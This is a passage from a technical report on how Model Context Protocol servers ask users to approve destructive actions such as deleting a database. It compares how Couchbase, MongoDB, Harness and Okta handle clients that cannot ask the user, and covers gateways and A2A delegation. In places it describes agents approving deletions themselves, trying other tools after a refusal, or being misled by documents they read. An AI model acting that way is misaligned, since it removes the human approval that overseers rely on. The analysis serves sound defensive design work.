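Servers MUST NOT assume that the client will answer or try again. A server that waits for the second call before deleting a database fails closed. If the assistant crashes or the developer goes home, request 8 never arrives and the database stays, without the server having to set a timer.

### Accept, decline and cancel

The `action` field has three possible values. "Accept" means the user submitted the form or confirmed the action, and "decline" means they explicitly refused. "Cancel" means they dismissed the question without choosing, for example by pressing Escape. The Model Context Protocol also counts a browser that fails to load as a cancellation, so "cancel" doesn't show that anyone saw the question.

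Servers MUST handle refusals and cancellations. The suggested responses are to offer an alternative after a refusal and to ask again later after a cancellation. A server may repeat its question several times, but clients built with the official TypeScript and Python libraries give up after ten rounds by default, which also limits how long a server can keep prompting a user who keeps closing the dialog.

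A client can return "accept" even when the user hasn't confirmed the operation. In the example above, the developer could submit the form with the box unticked. The client would then return "accept" with `confirm` set to false, and a server that checked only the action would delete the database against the developer's wishes. The TypeScript library doesn't check the submitted values against the requested schema for the server, so the server's own code has to do that.

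Clients that support default values SHOULD fill them in before showing the form. If the server's developer had written `"default": true`, the user would see a box already ticked, and one careless click would approve the deletion.

### Forms and web pages

Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the client displays the fields and sees what the user enters. In URL mode, the client asks the user for permission to open a web page, and the client can't see what the user does there. Servers MUST use URL mode for passwords, payment credentials and similar secrets. A server can use form mode for a yes-or-no question about a database, because the answer isn't a secret of this kind.

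In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. A server that deleted the database at that point would be acting before the user had decided whether to allow it. When the client repeats the call, the server must use the state token or its own records to check whether the user has finished on the page. If they haven't, it can ask again. Version 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol included a message to notify the client when the user had finished, but this was removed in July 2026 because the client now gets the outcome by repeating the call.

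URL mode can give the server better evidence than a form, because the user's decision reaches the server directly. The client MUST show the user the full address before opening the page, and MUST open it in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading the page or what the user types. The server MUST verify who opened the page, which it can do by comparing the user's login on the website with the account that authorised the MCP connection. The page could also require a passkey, which would give the server WebAuthn's signed flags. But this requires a website, user accounts and stored results, which a small server running on the developer's own machine may not have.

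A client declares the modes it supports inside the `elicitation` entry. If the entry is empty, the server must assume the client supports only form mode. The Model Context Protocol originally offered only forms, so older clients list no modes, and without this rule a server might send them a web address they can't handle. A company that accepts deletions only through its own website therefore has to check that the client lists `url`. A client may also declare `url` alone, in which case the server MUST NOT send it a form.

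### The state token

The server doesn't need to store request 7, because it can put any information it needs later in the state token. Here the token might record that the server asked about `project_old`. Any copy of the server can then handle request 8 without shared storage.

Clients MUST return the token exactly as they received it, and MUST NOT read or change it. A faulty or malicious client may break these rules, so the Model Context Protocol requires servers to treat the returned token as attacker-controlled input. If the token affects authorisation, access to resources or business logic, the server MUST protect it, for example with a MAC, and reject any token that fails the check. A server may skip this protection only when tampering could do nothing worse than make the request fail.

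A valid MAC shows that the server issued the token at some point, but not that it issued the token for this call. The server SHOULD therefore include three more things under the MAC and check them when the token returns:

- the authenticated user, so that one person's token is useless to another;
- a short expiry time;
- the original request, for instance the method's name and a digest of its arguments, so that approval to delete `project_old` doesn't apply to any other database.

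Even with all of these, a token can work more than once. The server only compares it with the current request, so the checks pass again if the same user repeats the same call before the token expires. This can happen by accident when a connection breaks before the result arrives, because the client has to send the call again as a new request. Repeating a database deletion usually has no further effect, but repeating a payment can transfer the money twice. Servers that need single use MUST enforce it themselves, which in practice means recording used tokens. If several copies of a server handle requests, they must share that record, which requires the shared storage the token was meant to avoid.

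The official libraries differ in how much of this they do. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the guide for the Python library, says the standard server class encrypts and authenticates every token by default. Each token is valid for ten minutes and only for the original tool and arguments. It is also tied to the user if the library can identify them. The default key exists only while the process runs, so a restart invalidates outstanding tokens and the client has to begin again. In the TypeScript library, the developer has to turn on the check. A helper signs the token but doesn't encrypt it, so the client can read its contents.

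If the server uses the Python library's built-in way of asking, the library also ties each answer to the exact wording of the question. This is valuable for approval, since a developer who agreed to delete "an empty test database" hasn't agreed to delete 48,210 customer records. But if the question included a live count and customers were still signing up, the count would change before the client repeated the call. The server would treat the answer as out of date and ask again, until the client reached its limit. The guide advises building questions from the tool's arguments alone, although that leaves out the detail that made the server better placed than the host to ask. A stable description, such as "contains customer records", might be a compromise.

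None of this protects the answer itself. The token authenticates what the server wrote, while `inputResponses` arrives without a signature from anyone.

### When the client hasn't declared elicitation

Two rules apply when a client that hasn't declared elicitation calls `delete_database`:

- The server MUST NOT send the question.
- The server MUST NOT rely on the missing capability. If processing the request "requires" it, the server MUST return a `MissingRequiredClientCapabilityError`, with the code -32021 and a list of what is missing.

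Neither rule defines when a confirmation is required, and neither requires a server to refuse an action when nobody can confirm it. The first rule governs only the question, so a server that deletes the database without asking still complies with it.

The second rule arguably forbids this. The Model Context Protocol defines `input_required` to mean that the request is incomplete and the server needs more information to process it. If a server would return that result to a client that can ask the user, it is in effect treating the answer as necessary, so it should return the error to a client that can't ask. This seems the more natural reading for a confirmation.

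It isn't conclusive, though, because asking the user is a MAY, and the server's developer could treat the question as a courtesy for clients that support it. The two rules don't prevent a server from having one policy for clients with elicitation and another for those without. A violation would also be hard to spot, because a client that can't show questions never learns that the server left one out, so in practice the developer decides how the server treats such clients.

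A third passage, in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* (the Python library's copy of the message definitions), adds little. It lists the invalid-parameters error as a response to a server that requests an undeclared mode. This entry is probably left over from legacy versions, where the server sent the question as a request and the client could reply with an error. A modern client receives the question inside a result.

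The TypeScript library supports the strict reading, provided that the server's code always asks for confirmation. The developer writes a function that returns the question, and the library checks which capabilities the client declared before sending it. If the client did not declare elicitation, the library sends error -32021 instead of the question. Over HTTP, this error usually has status 400, but if the reply has already started, the status stays 200 and the error is sent inside the reply.

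According to the Python guide, if the client's developer hasn't supplied a function to answer the server's questions, the library responds to each one with an error, and the tool call ends with the message "Elicitation not supported". The server never receives an acceptance, so the database is safe in this case as well.

If a client can't ask the user for confirmation, returning the error is safer than hiding `delete_database` from it. The error identifies what is missing, and hiding the tool may not be allowed. Under the Model Context Protocol, the list of tools MUST NOT vary by connection but MAY vary with the user's authorisation, since credentials arrive with each request. Capabilities also arrive with each request, so the same reasoning would seem to allow the list to vary with them, but the rule mentions only authorisation.

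### Questions for legacy clients

The TypeScript library's converter for legacy clients, called the legacy shim, is on by default. The shim checks the capabilities from the opening handshake, sends the question over the live session, and waits up to ten minutes for an answer. It then runs the developer's function again with the answer, which from inside the function is indistinguishable from a modern client repeating the call. The shim allows eight rounds of questions instead of ten because the original call stays open the whole time.

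The Model Context Protocol documents several setups in which the question can't get through:

| Legacy setup | What happens to the question | How the tool call ends |
|---|---|---|
| Live session, client declared elicitation | The client receives it | Depends on the user's answer |
| Live session, client didn't declare elicitation | The shim doesn't send it | Immediate refusal |
| HTTP without a session (the default) | The shim has no way to send it | Immediate refusal |
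| HTTP server limited to plain JSON replies | The connection drops it | Error after ten minutes |
| Shim turned off | The library doesn't convert it | Immediate internal error, code -32603 |

All of these setups fail closed as long as the code always asks first. The ten-minute wait is the worst failure for the user, who gets no sign that a question was sent. An operator might well mistake the wait for a slow database.

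The Python library has no such conversion for server functions that return the question themselves. On a legacy connection, these functions also fail with error -32603, and the guide tells developers who serve both eras to check the protocol version first. Developers then have to write a separate branch for legacy clients and decide again there whether an unconfirmed deletion may go ahead. The TypeScript approach is safer in this respect because the same code covers both eras.

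The refusals also differ in whether clients should show them to the model. Error -32021 is a protocol error, which a client MAY show to the model. The shim reports its refusals of tool calls as failed tool results, which clients SHOULD show to the model so that it can correct itself. If the model sees why the deletion failed, it can explain the problem to the developer, but it may also try another tool that does the same job. The approval step therefore has to cover every tool on the server that can delete data, including any that runs arbitrary queries.

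### Automatic answers

A client's declaration that it supports elicitation, even when true, means only that some program can answer the server's questions. According to Model Context Protocol's *client/client*, a developer using the TypeScript library declares the capability and registers a function to handle these questions. The library checks the format of both question and answer, but not whether the function involves a person.

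In an example from the Python library's own guide, the client answers without asking the user. A server asks which region a new database should live in, and the client's function immediately returns "accept" with a hard-coded region, `eu-west-1`. This is reasonable for a region, since a company may keep all its databases in one place and asking each time would only annoy people. But the same kind of function could accept a deletion, and the server would receive exactly the message it gets when a person clicks "Confirm".

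A client that accepts deletions automatically probably breaks the specification's rules on elicitation. The Model Context Protocol describes an acceptance as the user's explicit approval, and clients MUST let users review and change their answers to a form before sending them. The description of the exchange is less clear. It says the client gathers information "from the user or other sources", which could be read as allowing automatic answers, but that sentence also covers two older kinds of request that don't need a person's answer, for text from a language model and for a list of directories.

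Part of the difficulty is that MCP uses the same mechanism to request information and to request approval. Information, such as a region, can come from any source as long as it is correct, but approval must be a particular person's decision. MCP has no standard field to mark a request as one that only a person may answer, or to record in the response who answered it.

The server also can't solve this by trusting clients it recognizes by name. Clients report their own names and versions, MCP doesn't verify this information, and servers SHOULD NOT rely on it for security decisions.

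According to its list of changes since July, the next version of the Model Context Protocol restores an optional metadata field to both questions and answers, which the maintainers had removed by mistake. A company that wrote both the client and the server could use that field for a signed proof that someone had passed a check. Clients from other companies wouldn't support this use unless a later specification defined it.

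### Tool annotations

The host's own prompt doesn't depend on elicitation, but the host has to decide which calls deserve one, and often the only guide is what the server says about its tools. Since version 2025-03-26, servers have been able to attach annotations to each tool. In a post on how clients use them, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four that describe a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a host might do if true |
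|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Changes may destroy data, not just add to it | True | Warn the user or ask for confirmation |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Treat the output with suspicion |

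If a server provides no annotations, the host should assume by default that a tool can change and destroy things. Many servers leave annotations out, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply this default.

The maintainers debated whether to include annotations at all. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the review what a client could do with information it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and require clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. According to the C# library's blunter documentation, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

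The objection is strongest when a hint removes a prompt. A server can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files, and a host that relies on the label would run the tool without asking the user. Falsely labeling a tool destructive only causes an unnecessary prompt. A host could therefore accept hints that add prompts no matter which server sends them, but accept hints that remove prompts only from servers its owner trusts. Most clients, however, treat a user installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinction.

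Even an honest server's annotations are an imprecise guide to which calls need approval, because they describe the tool rather than the individual call. For example, `delete_database` has the same `destructiveHint` for every database. A working group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is considering whether the software should evaluate some annotations at the time of the call instead.

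A database server can set `destructiveHint` without negotiating anything, so the hint works even with clients that don't support elicitation. But the server isn't told whether the host acted on the hint, so the hint can't replace the server's own question to the user. If safety depends on a statement being true, the maintainers want something firmer than a hint to enforce it, such as the authorisation system. For `project_old`, that could mean giving the coding assistant an account that has no right to delete databases.

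## Four tool servers: what happens when the client cannot ask the user

MCP lets each server's developer decide what a deletion tool does when the client hasn't declared support for elicitation. Four companies have published their choices in documentation or code. Couchbase and MongoDB make databases, Harness sells software for building and deploying code, and Okta manages companies' user accounts and sign-in. All four servers can ask the user for confirmation when the client supports elicitation, but they behave very differently when it doesn't.

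Suppose a developer asks an assistant to delete an item named `project_old` on each of the four tool servers: a document in Couchbase, a database in MongoDB, a pipeline in Harness and a user group in Okta. The client doesn't support elicitation, and the developer has turned off the host's own prompts.

### Couchbase and MongoDB go ahead

Couchbase's server requires confirmation only for tools listed by the operator who sets it up, and the list is empty by default. If the operator lists `delete_document_by_id`, the server sends a confirmation question to clients that support elicitation. For other clients, Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* (2026), dated 22 August, says, "The tool executes without confirmation." The server then deletes the document, and Couchbase mentions no warning to the user or log entry. This is a downgrade measured against the server's own policy,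 because the operator required confirmation and the server skipped it. The setting applies to named tools rather than actions, so the operator has to list every tool that can delete data.

By default, MongoDB's server requests confirmation before dropping a database or a collection, deleting many documents, creating a database user or adding addresses to an access list. In a copy of the code from about February 2026, hosted by the MCP server directory Glama, the function that requests confirmation first checks whether the client declared support for elicitation. If it didn't, the function returns `true`, the same value as when a user picks "Yes". A comment above the function describes this behaviour, so MongoDB's developers evidently intended it.

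The function returns only true or false, so the code that then drops `project_old` can't tell whether the user consented or the client had no way to ask. The function doesn't log the difference either. One of MongoDB's tests, also on Glama, covers this case by calling `drop-database` from a client with no capabilities. The test expects an error about a missing database connection, which the call can reach only by getting past the confirmation.

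If the client supports elicitation but the request to the user produces an error, the MongoDB developers' tests require the tool to stop. This is stricter than their treatment of clients that do not support elicitation.

An operator could easily miss this. The MCP Registry, the official list of MCP servers, describes the confirmation option in MongoDB's version 1.10.0 with the words "Requires the client to support elicitation." From that, an operator might reasonably conclude that the listed tools won't run for clients that don't support it.

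### Harness blocks only deletion

According to Harness' *Approvals and safety*, the server blocks `harness_delete` if the client doesn't support elicitation, but lets `harness_create`, `harness_update` and `harness_execute` proceed without a dialog. This is less strict than the page's opening promise that the server asks before it changes anything and stops when it can't get confirmation. The assistant therefore couldn't delete the pipeline `project_old`, but it could run or overwrite it without anyone's approval.

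Treating deletion more strictly makes sense, but a tool's name is a rough guide to how much damage a call can do. Running a pipeline may put faulty code into production, which could be worse than deleting an unused pipeline. Harness already has a finer scale. For unattended jobs, an operator can set a risk threshold of `none`, `low_write`, `medium_write`, `high_write` or `all`. Operations at or below the threshold run without a prompt, but only `all` also lifts the block on deletion.

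The documented fallback doesn't use this scale. Even at the default of `none`, which Harness describes as "always prompt", a client that doesn't support elicitation can run a pipeline without confirmation. A fallback based on the risk levels could also block the most dangerous runs and updates.

Over HTTP, a client can send a header to tighten the operator's threshold for its session, which leads to more prompts, but it can't loosen the threshold. Other servers could copy this part of the design.

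### Okta gives the question to the model

Okta (2026) added confirmations to its open-source server on 4 March 2026, under the title "Human oversight for destructive actions". If the client doesn't support elicitation, the server returns structured data instead of a dialog. According to Okta's current guide, the language model can use this data to relay the request to the user.

The tests for group deletion, which Okta (2026) publishes with the code, show what the model should do next:

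1. The model calls `delete_group` for `project_old`. The server deletes nothing. It returns data that marks the deletion as needing confirmation and names a second tool, `confirm_delete_group`.
2. The model asks the developer whether to go ahead.
3. If the developer agrees, the model calls the second tool with the group's ID and a fixed confirmation word, and the server deletes the group.

The second step happens only in the conversation, so the server gets no evidence that it happened. The tests check that the returned message names the group and the second tool, but not that it includes an instruction for the model to ask anyone. Okta uses the same two-tool arrangement for deleting applications.

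User accounts get less protection than groups. In a separate set of tests, Okta (2026) expects the server to deactivate or delete a user immediately when the client can't ask. According to a comment, users never had a separate confirmation tool, so the server keeps its earlier behaviour. However, the guide lists both actions among those that require explicit confirmation, and it describes only the relayed request for clients without elicitation. Unless Okta has since changed the code, administrators who rely on the guide will expect a check that the server doesn't make. Deleting someone's account is hardly less serious than deleting a group, so severity can't explain the difference.

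Okta's user tools also proceed if the client supports elicitation but the attempt to ask fails with an error. A temporary fault could therefore remove the approval step even though the developer is at the screen and the client can normally show the question. Browsers made a similar mistake when they treated any failed TLS handshake as a sign of an old server.

Okta's code keeps a better record than MongoDB's. Okta (2026) tests a shared function that reports separately whether the action is confirmed and whether elicitation took place, so the server could log a confirmation without elicitation as distinct from a user's answer. By default, the function returns the data for the model. It confirms automatically only if developers choose that for a tool, as they presumably did for the user tools.

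### The four responses compared

When the client cannot ask the user, the servers respond in four ways: they proceed, refuse, decide based on severity, or pass the question to the model. Okta's server responds in two of these ways, depending on what the assistant tries to delete.

| Server and action | With elicitation | Without elicitation | What the user or log is told | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
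| Couchbase: a tool on the operator's list | Asks first | Runs the tool | No notice documented | Proceed |
| MongoDB: drop a database | Asks first, naming the database | Drops it | The confirmation function logs nothing | Proceed |
| Harness: delete | Asks first, with a summary | Blocks the deletion | Wording of the refusal not documented | Decide by severity |
| Harness: create, update or execute | Asks first, with a summary | Goes ahead | No dialog | Decide by severity |
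| Okta: delete a group or application | Asks first | Returns data naming a second tool | The model gets a message to relay | Hand to the model |
| Okta: deactivate or delete a user | Asks first | Goes ahead | The same success message as after a confirmed action | Proceed |

The success message for Okta's user tools is a particular problem for anyone who reviews the conversation later, because it confirms that the server deleted the account but doesn't indicate that nobody approved the deletion.

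### Why a relayed question is a weaker check

With elicitation, the user sees the server's own question and answers it without the model having to take part. The Model Context Protocol also requires the client to make clear which server sent the question and to let the user decline or cancel.

A model that relays the question decides whether to ask it, how to describe the deletion and what counts as agreement. A developer who types "fine, tidy it up" may have meant some old files, while the model takes the reply as consent to delete a group. The developer might never see the group's name.

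The model also chose the deletion, so its confirmation isn't an independent check. If it misunderstood the request or was misled by a document it read, as agents were in Han's experiments, it may make the same mistake when it confirms. The fixed word doesn't help, because it shows only that the caller followed the server's instructions.

Okta's fallback still seems better than deleting the group on the first call. Many models will probably ask for confirmation as intended, and a host that prompts before each tool call has two chances to involve the developer. Elicitation doesn't guarantee that a person answers either, but a client that accepts a deletion automatically probably breaks MCP's rules, whereas Okta's fallback is designed to take the answer from the model.

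A stronger fallback would give the model a link to a page where an administrator signs in and confirms the deletion. The model could fail to pass the link on, but it couldn't approve the deletion itself unless it had access to the administrator's signed-in browser. This would work much like elicitation's URL mode, but the client wouldn't need to support that mode.

### Servers that refuse

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, which gives agents access to its cloud platform, may refuse to run some tools when the client can't ask the user. According to Microsoft's *What are the Azure MCP Server tools?*, tools that handle passwords and other secrets require the user's consent before they run, and only automated scenarios can bypass this. A start option turns the confirmations off, but Microsoft advises against using it. This suggests that the server refuses, but Microsoft doesn't specify what happens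 when the client can't ask. MongoDB also uses "requires" to describe its option, but its code proceeds in that case.

The documentation of django-stateless-mcp, a library for adding MCP tools to websites built with the Django framework, has a clearer example. In its *Recipe* (2026), the `delete_customer` tool returns a question on the first call and deletes the customer only if a later call brings back an acceptance with the confirmation set to true. The code has no separate branch for clients that can't ask the user, and the tool deletes nothing if no answer comes back.

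The recipe treats missing information differently. Its tool for creating a customer asks only for details that are missing or invalid, so it still works through a client without elicitation if the agent supplied valid details at the start. This distinction is useful because general advice about fallbacks often covers both missing information and missing approval. For example, AWS recommends that servers behind its gateway prepare for clients without elicitation and suggests default values as one option, but a default can only fill in a missing detail, not replace a user's approval.

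A helper function from another server, also on Glama, logs a warning and raises an error if the client doesn't support forms. MongoDB could log a similar warning even if it still let the deletion proceed. Operators could then at least see how often this happens.

### The case for proceeding

Couchbase and MongoDB have a reasonable defence. Many clients couldn't show confirmation questions when these features appeared, so a strict rule would have made some tools useless to many customers. The host may prompt the user anyway. Operators who don't want the risk can disable the tool or make the server read-only.

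The point about client support was stronger in February 2026 than it is now. Cursor had added elicitation in August 2025, but Claude Code followed only on 14 March 2026, and Codex merged support for questions from servers on 8 April. By 10 August, django-stateless-mcp counted support in 6 of 11 clients. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, which also describes the situation in August, lists form support in 8 of 10. The two lists overlap on six clients and agree about all of them. Together they cover 15 products, of which 10 support forms:

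| Kind of product | Supports forms | No support, or none documented |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tools and general agents | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot CLI, Copilot in VS Code, Copilot in Visual Studio, Cursor, Goose | Gemini CLI |
| Chat applications | None | Claude.ai, Claude Desktop, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Developer libraries and test tools | Cloudflare Agents SDK, Vercel AI SDK, MCP Inspector | None |

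These figures count products rather than users, so they can't show what share of deletion requests would come from a client that can't ask the user. The consumer Gemini app doesn't matter much here, because its users can't add their own servers. Claude Desktop matters more, because it is one of only two clients that Okta's guide gives setup instructions for. An administrator who followed the Claude Desktop instructions in August would have seen no dialog before the server deleted a user.

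Questions can also fail in clients that officially support them. Vercel notes an unresolved report that questions make Cursor hang on Windows, and in Goose a question times out after five minutes. These faults would frustrate users of a strict server, but they are more a reason to fix the clients than to let a server delete a database without confirmation.

Refusing would now rarely affect people using the coding tools in the table, but it would block the tool completely for anyone using a chat application. They could still switch clients or delete the item through the company's own website or tools. That inconvenience seems tolerable for dropping a database, which people do rarely, but much greater for routine updates. This difference supports Harness's decision to treat deletion separately, even if its dividing line is crude.

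### Can the host's prompt make up for the missing question?

The argument from host prompts is stronger than it first appears, at least for MongoDB. The server's confirmation question includes the database's name before a drop and the filter before a deletion of many documents. Both come from the tool call's arguments, which a good host prompt also shows. If the host asks before it sends `drop-database` with the argument `project_old`, the developer sees much the same information and can refuse in time. The missing question matters more on a server that would have looked up the contents and warned about live customer records.

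However, the server can't check whether the host prompted the user, and MongoDB's code lets the deletion proceed either way. The developer in the example had turned the prompts off, so nobody confirmed the deletion.

Unattended jobs are a harder case for this argument, because nobody may be there to see a host prompt. Okta recommends a sign-in method without a browser for automation and for systems without a screen, because it needs no user intervention. A client on such a system has good reason not to declare elicitation. If such a client asks to delete a user, the missing capability is a hint that no person is watching, yet Okta's server goes ahead. Harness is more careful. Its operators must set the threshold to `all` before unattended jobs can delete things, so someone has made that decision in advance.

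### What operators can turn off

The operator's controls are the strongest part of the defence, because they work with every client and don't depend on negotiation. Couchbase's server doesn't load tools the operator has disabled, and in read-only mode it doesn't load tools that can write. Harness's read-only mode blocks creating, updating, deleting and executing. Since June 2026, Okta's server has supported loading only the tools that match the permissions an administrator granted, so an assistant without permission to manage users wouldn't get a tool for deleting them.

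MongoDB lets operators disable tools by name, category or type of operation, such as `delete`. It also advises them to "always enable read-only mode" in typical use, but this mode is off by default. An operator who accepts the defaults therefore gets a server that can drop databases, with a confirmation step that depends on the client.

Operators can't use these controls to allow a deletion only if a person confirms it, which is probably what many of them want. Disabling `drop-database` removes it for every client, including those that can ask the user, while leaving it enabled lets some clients use it without confirmation. None of the options that the MCP Registry lists for MongoDB's version 1.10.0 makes the server refuse when it can't ask. MongoDB could add such an option with little work, since the confirmation function already checks whether the client supports elicitation and would only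 need to return `false` instead of `true` when the client doesn't.

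## Gateways and delegated agents: approval that must cross several connections

A server can send a question only to the program that called it. In the examples so far, that program was part of the application in front of the developer. But the call may pass through other software first, such as a gateway that checks credentials. The coding assistant may also hand the clean-up to another agent, which then calls the database server itself. A confirmation question has to travel back over every connection that the call crossed, and the answer usually has to reach the server by the same route.

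### What survives a chain of connections

MCP negotiates capabilities separately on each connection. A gateway acts as a server towards the client and as a client towards the database server, which therefore receives the gateway's list of capabilities, not the assistant's. If Mᵢ is the set of question modes that connection *i* can carry, the server can use only

M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ,

and an extra connection can only shrink this set. Suppose the assistant and the database server both support forms and web pages, but the gateway and the assistant communicate under version 2025-06-18, which has only forms. If the company accepts deletions only through its own website, the server has no acceptable way to ask, although the programs at both ends support one.

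A gateway can misreport a client's capabilities. If it declares an approval capability that the client lacks, the server sends an approval request that nobody can answer. A server that deletes only after an acceptance is delayed but doesn't drop the database. If the gateway omits a capability that the client has, a server like MongoDB's drops the database without requesting approval.

The two sides of a gateway may also use different protocol versions. A legacy server sends its question as a separate request, and according to Model Context Protocol, a TypeScript client on a modern connection drops such requests without answering them. A gateway that forwarded the question unchanged would therefore lose it. Instead, the gateway must convert the question into an `input_required` result and later convert the answer back.

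### Amazon's AgentCore gateway

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gateway that puts several MCP servers, called targets, behind one address. According to AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway*, the gateway declares elicitation to a target only if the client has declared it and the protocol version supports it, and passes on only the modes that the client listed. AWS gives 2025-03-26 as the earliest version for form mode, although MCP introduced it one version later.

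What else the question needs depends on the version:

| | Up to 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the client declares elicitation | In the opening handshake | In every request |
| How the question reaches the client | As a separate request on an open stream, with a new ID from the gateway | As the result of the call, which the client then repeats |
| What the gateway's operator must set | Sessions and response streaming | Version 2026-07-28 on the list of supported versions |

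These settings make the gateway's operator a third party to the negotiation. If the operator leaves sessions off, confirmation questions cannot reach any legacy client, even if the client and server both support them.

If a target sends a question for the user even though the gateway declared no support for questions, the gateway returns error -32601, "Method not found", to the target. The target may pass this on as a failed tool call, in which case the developer sees what looks like a programming mistake, with no indication that the client can't show questions. AWS describes the same error for modern connections, where the question is a result rather than a request, but doesn't explain how the gateway rejects a result. Modern clients get the clearer missing-capability error only when the gateway itself needs to ask something.

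If the link between client and gateway breaks while a question is pending, the gateway discards the question and the client has to repeat the call, so a lost connection doesn't count as approval. The gateway also forwards the state token without storing it, so the target still has to check the token.

### Using a default or skipping the operation

AWS tells developers of targets to write a fallback, "such as using default values or skipping the operation". For an approval step, these two fallbacks can have opposite results. If the operation is a deletion, skipping it fails closed, but using a default answer of "yes" fails open.

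The sample code doesn't show which one a developer should choose. It sends the prompt "Confirm this action?" and, if that causes an error, logs a warning and runs `default_action()`, which the developer has to supply. That function could either refuse the action or go ahead and delete. The sample also treats every error alike, so a dropped connection leads to the same fallback as a client without elicitation. For a confirmation, the function should refuse the action, whatever caused the error.

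AWS's sample clients have a related problem. They request the deletion of a file named `important-file`, and four of the five that handle forms accept the server's elicitation request without waiting for a person. The samples are meant to show the message format, and developers are supposed to replace the automatic acceptance. Until they do, these clients declare support for elicitation but approve every request.

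### Declaring only what the developer has built

Cloudflare's agent library declares an elicitation mode only if the developer has registered a function to handle it. *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* describes two such functions, one for forms and one for web pages. If the developer registers neither, the library declares no elicitation support, "which lets the server use its fallback".

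The sample function is safer than AWS's because it throws an error until the developer writes the code that shows the question to the user. Until then, a server that waits for an acceptance is safe, but Okta's tools for deleting users would still go ahead, because they continue when the question fails.

A function can also be registered when no user is present. Cloudflare's library stores the declared modes while the agent is inactive, and the functions reattach when it restarts. The agent can therefore keep declaring elicitation after the user has closed the browser. This seems acceptable if the server waits, since the question just goes unanswered.

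Some gateways avoid this bookkeeping. Aklivity's *Elicitation* describes one that relays questions and answers without interpreting them and needs no configuration to do so. But a client that supports only forms never receives a question that needs a web page, so the server has to "fall back or fail the call". AWS, Cloudflare and Aklivity all leave the outcome to the server when the client can't ask the user, so a client's truthful declaration of what it supports is useful only if the server's fallback is safe.

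When a server returns a missing-capability error through a gateway, the error lists what was missing from the gateway's request. Model Context Protocol therefore advises a proxy to translate the error instead of passing it on unchanged. Suppose the assistant declared support for web pages, but the gateway left this out of its own request. If the gateway passed on the original error, the assistant would report that it lacked a capability it had already declared, and the developer might debug the wrong program.

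### How one agent describes itself to another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for agents that hand work to each other. The requesting agent is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list a November release that implements version 1.0.0 of the protocol.

Each server publishes an agent card, a JSON document with its name, skills, addresses, protocol versions and sign-in requirements. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card also lists four optional capabilities:

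- streaming of results;
- notifications to a web address that the client supplies;
- extensions to the protocol;
- a more detailed card for clients that have signed in.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* has the same four, none of which concerns human approval. The card describes only the agent that does the work. In its request, the client can state a protocol version, the extensions it wants and the output types it accepts, but there is no standard field for whether it can reach a person.

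Amazon's gateway declares support for elicitation to a target only after the client has declared it. An agent that receives work over A2A and then calls an MCP server gets no such declaration. It can declare support without knowing whether anyone further back in the chain will answer, or omit the declaration and get whatever fallback the server's developer chose.

### How a task pauses

Every A2A task can pause, so pausing doesn't require a separate capability. The state `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` means the agent needs more input from the user, and `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` means it needs authorisation. The specification gives human approval before a destructive action as an example of authorisation. Unlike MCP's elicitation, A2A therefore distinguishes missing information from missing approval.

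Suppose the coding assistant gives the clean-up to an operations agent, which asks a database agent to delete `project_old`. The database agent's owner requires a person's approval:

1. The database agent sets its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and MUST normally attach a message explaining what it needs.
2. The operations agent receives the message. It may reject or negotiate the request, provide the authorisation itself, or contact "another human, agent, or service".
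3. It may instead set its own task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, which passes the request back to the coding assistant.
4. The assistant has the same choices, one of which is to ask the developer.
5. The authorisation reaches the database agent, normally over a separate channel, and the deletion goes ahead.

If every agent passes the request back and nobody responds, the task stays paused and the database isn't deleted. But A2A doesn't require any of them to pass it back. The operations agent could approve the deletion on its own, and the specification doesn't define what evidence of a person's decision the database agent should demand.

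### What the first agent's user learns

A2A does not guarantee that the developer learns that the database agent needed approval. The operations agent may resolve the request without telling the assistant. The database agent may also contact a person directly, such as the database's owner, and continue as soon as that person agrees. The specification warns that a client may not know when this happens, and recommends that clients subscribe to updates, register for notifications or check the task's status periodically. These measures inform the operations agent but not the developer, who is two connections away.

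The conversation isn't a dependable record either. Under A2A, messages MUST NOT be treated as a reliable way to deliver critical information, and each agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history. *Advanced*, from the agent-building library AG2, describes a client that passes the remote agent's question to a local function, which can ask a person. The client then continues, and the question doesn't appear in the final response, so anyone who reads only that response won't know it was asked.

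The database's owner may be the right person to approve this, since they can probably judge better than the developer whether `project_old` can be deleted. The developer should still learn that somebody else approved a deletion in a task they started, but A2A leaves it to the agents in between to tell them.

### What a required extension does

A company could fill part of this gap with an extension. A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* explains that anyone can define one and that extensions are off by default. The client names the extensions it wants in a request header, and the agent's response should list those it turned on. The agent can ignore any it doesn't support.

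If an agent's card marks an extension as `required` and the client doesn't declare support for it, the agent MUST return an `ExtensionSupportRequiredError`. An approval extension could therefore require the calling agent to pass each approval request to a person and return signed evidence of the answer. None of the guide's example extensions does this.

In A2A, an agent that doesn't support the requested version of an extension MUST NOT switch to an older one. It proceeds without the extension if it is optional and returns an error if it is required. For the protocol itself, the specification advises clients that need the newest features to request a specific version and avoid automatic fallback, "to prevent silently losing functionality". However, a client that omits the version header gets the older behaviour of version 0.3.

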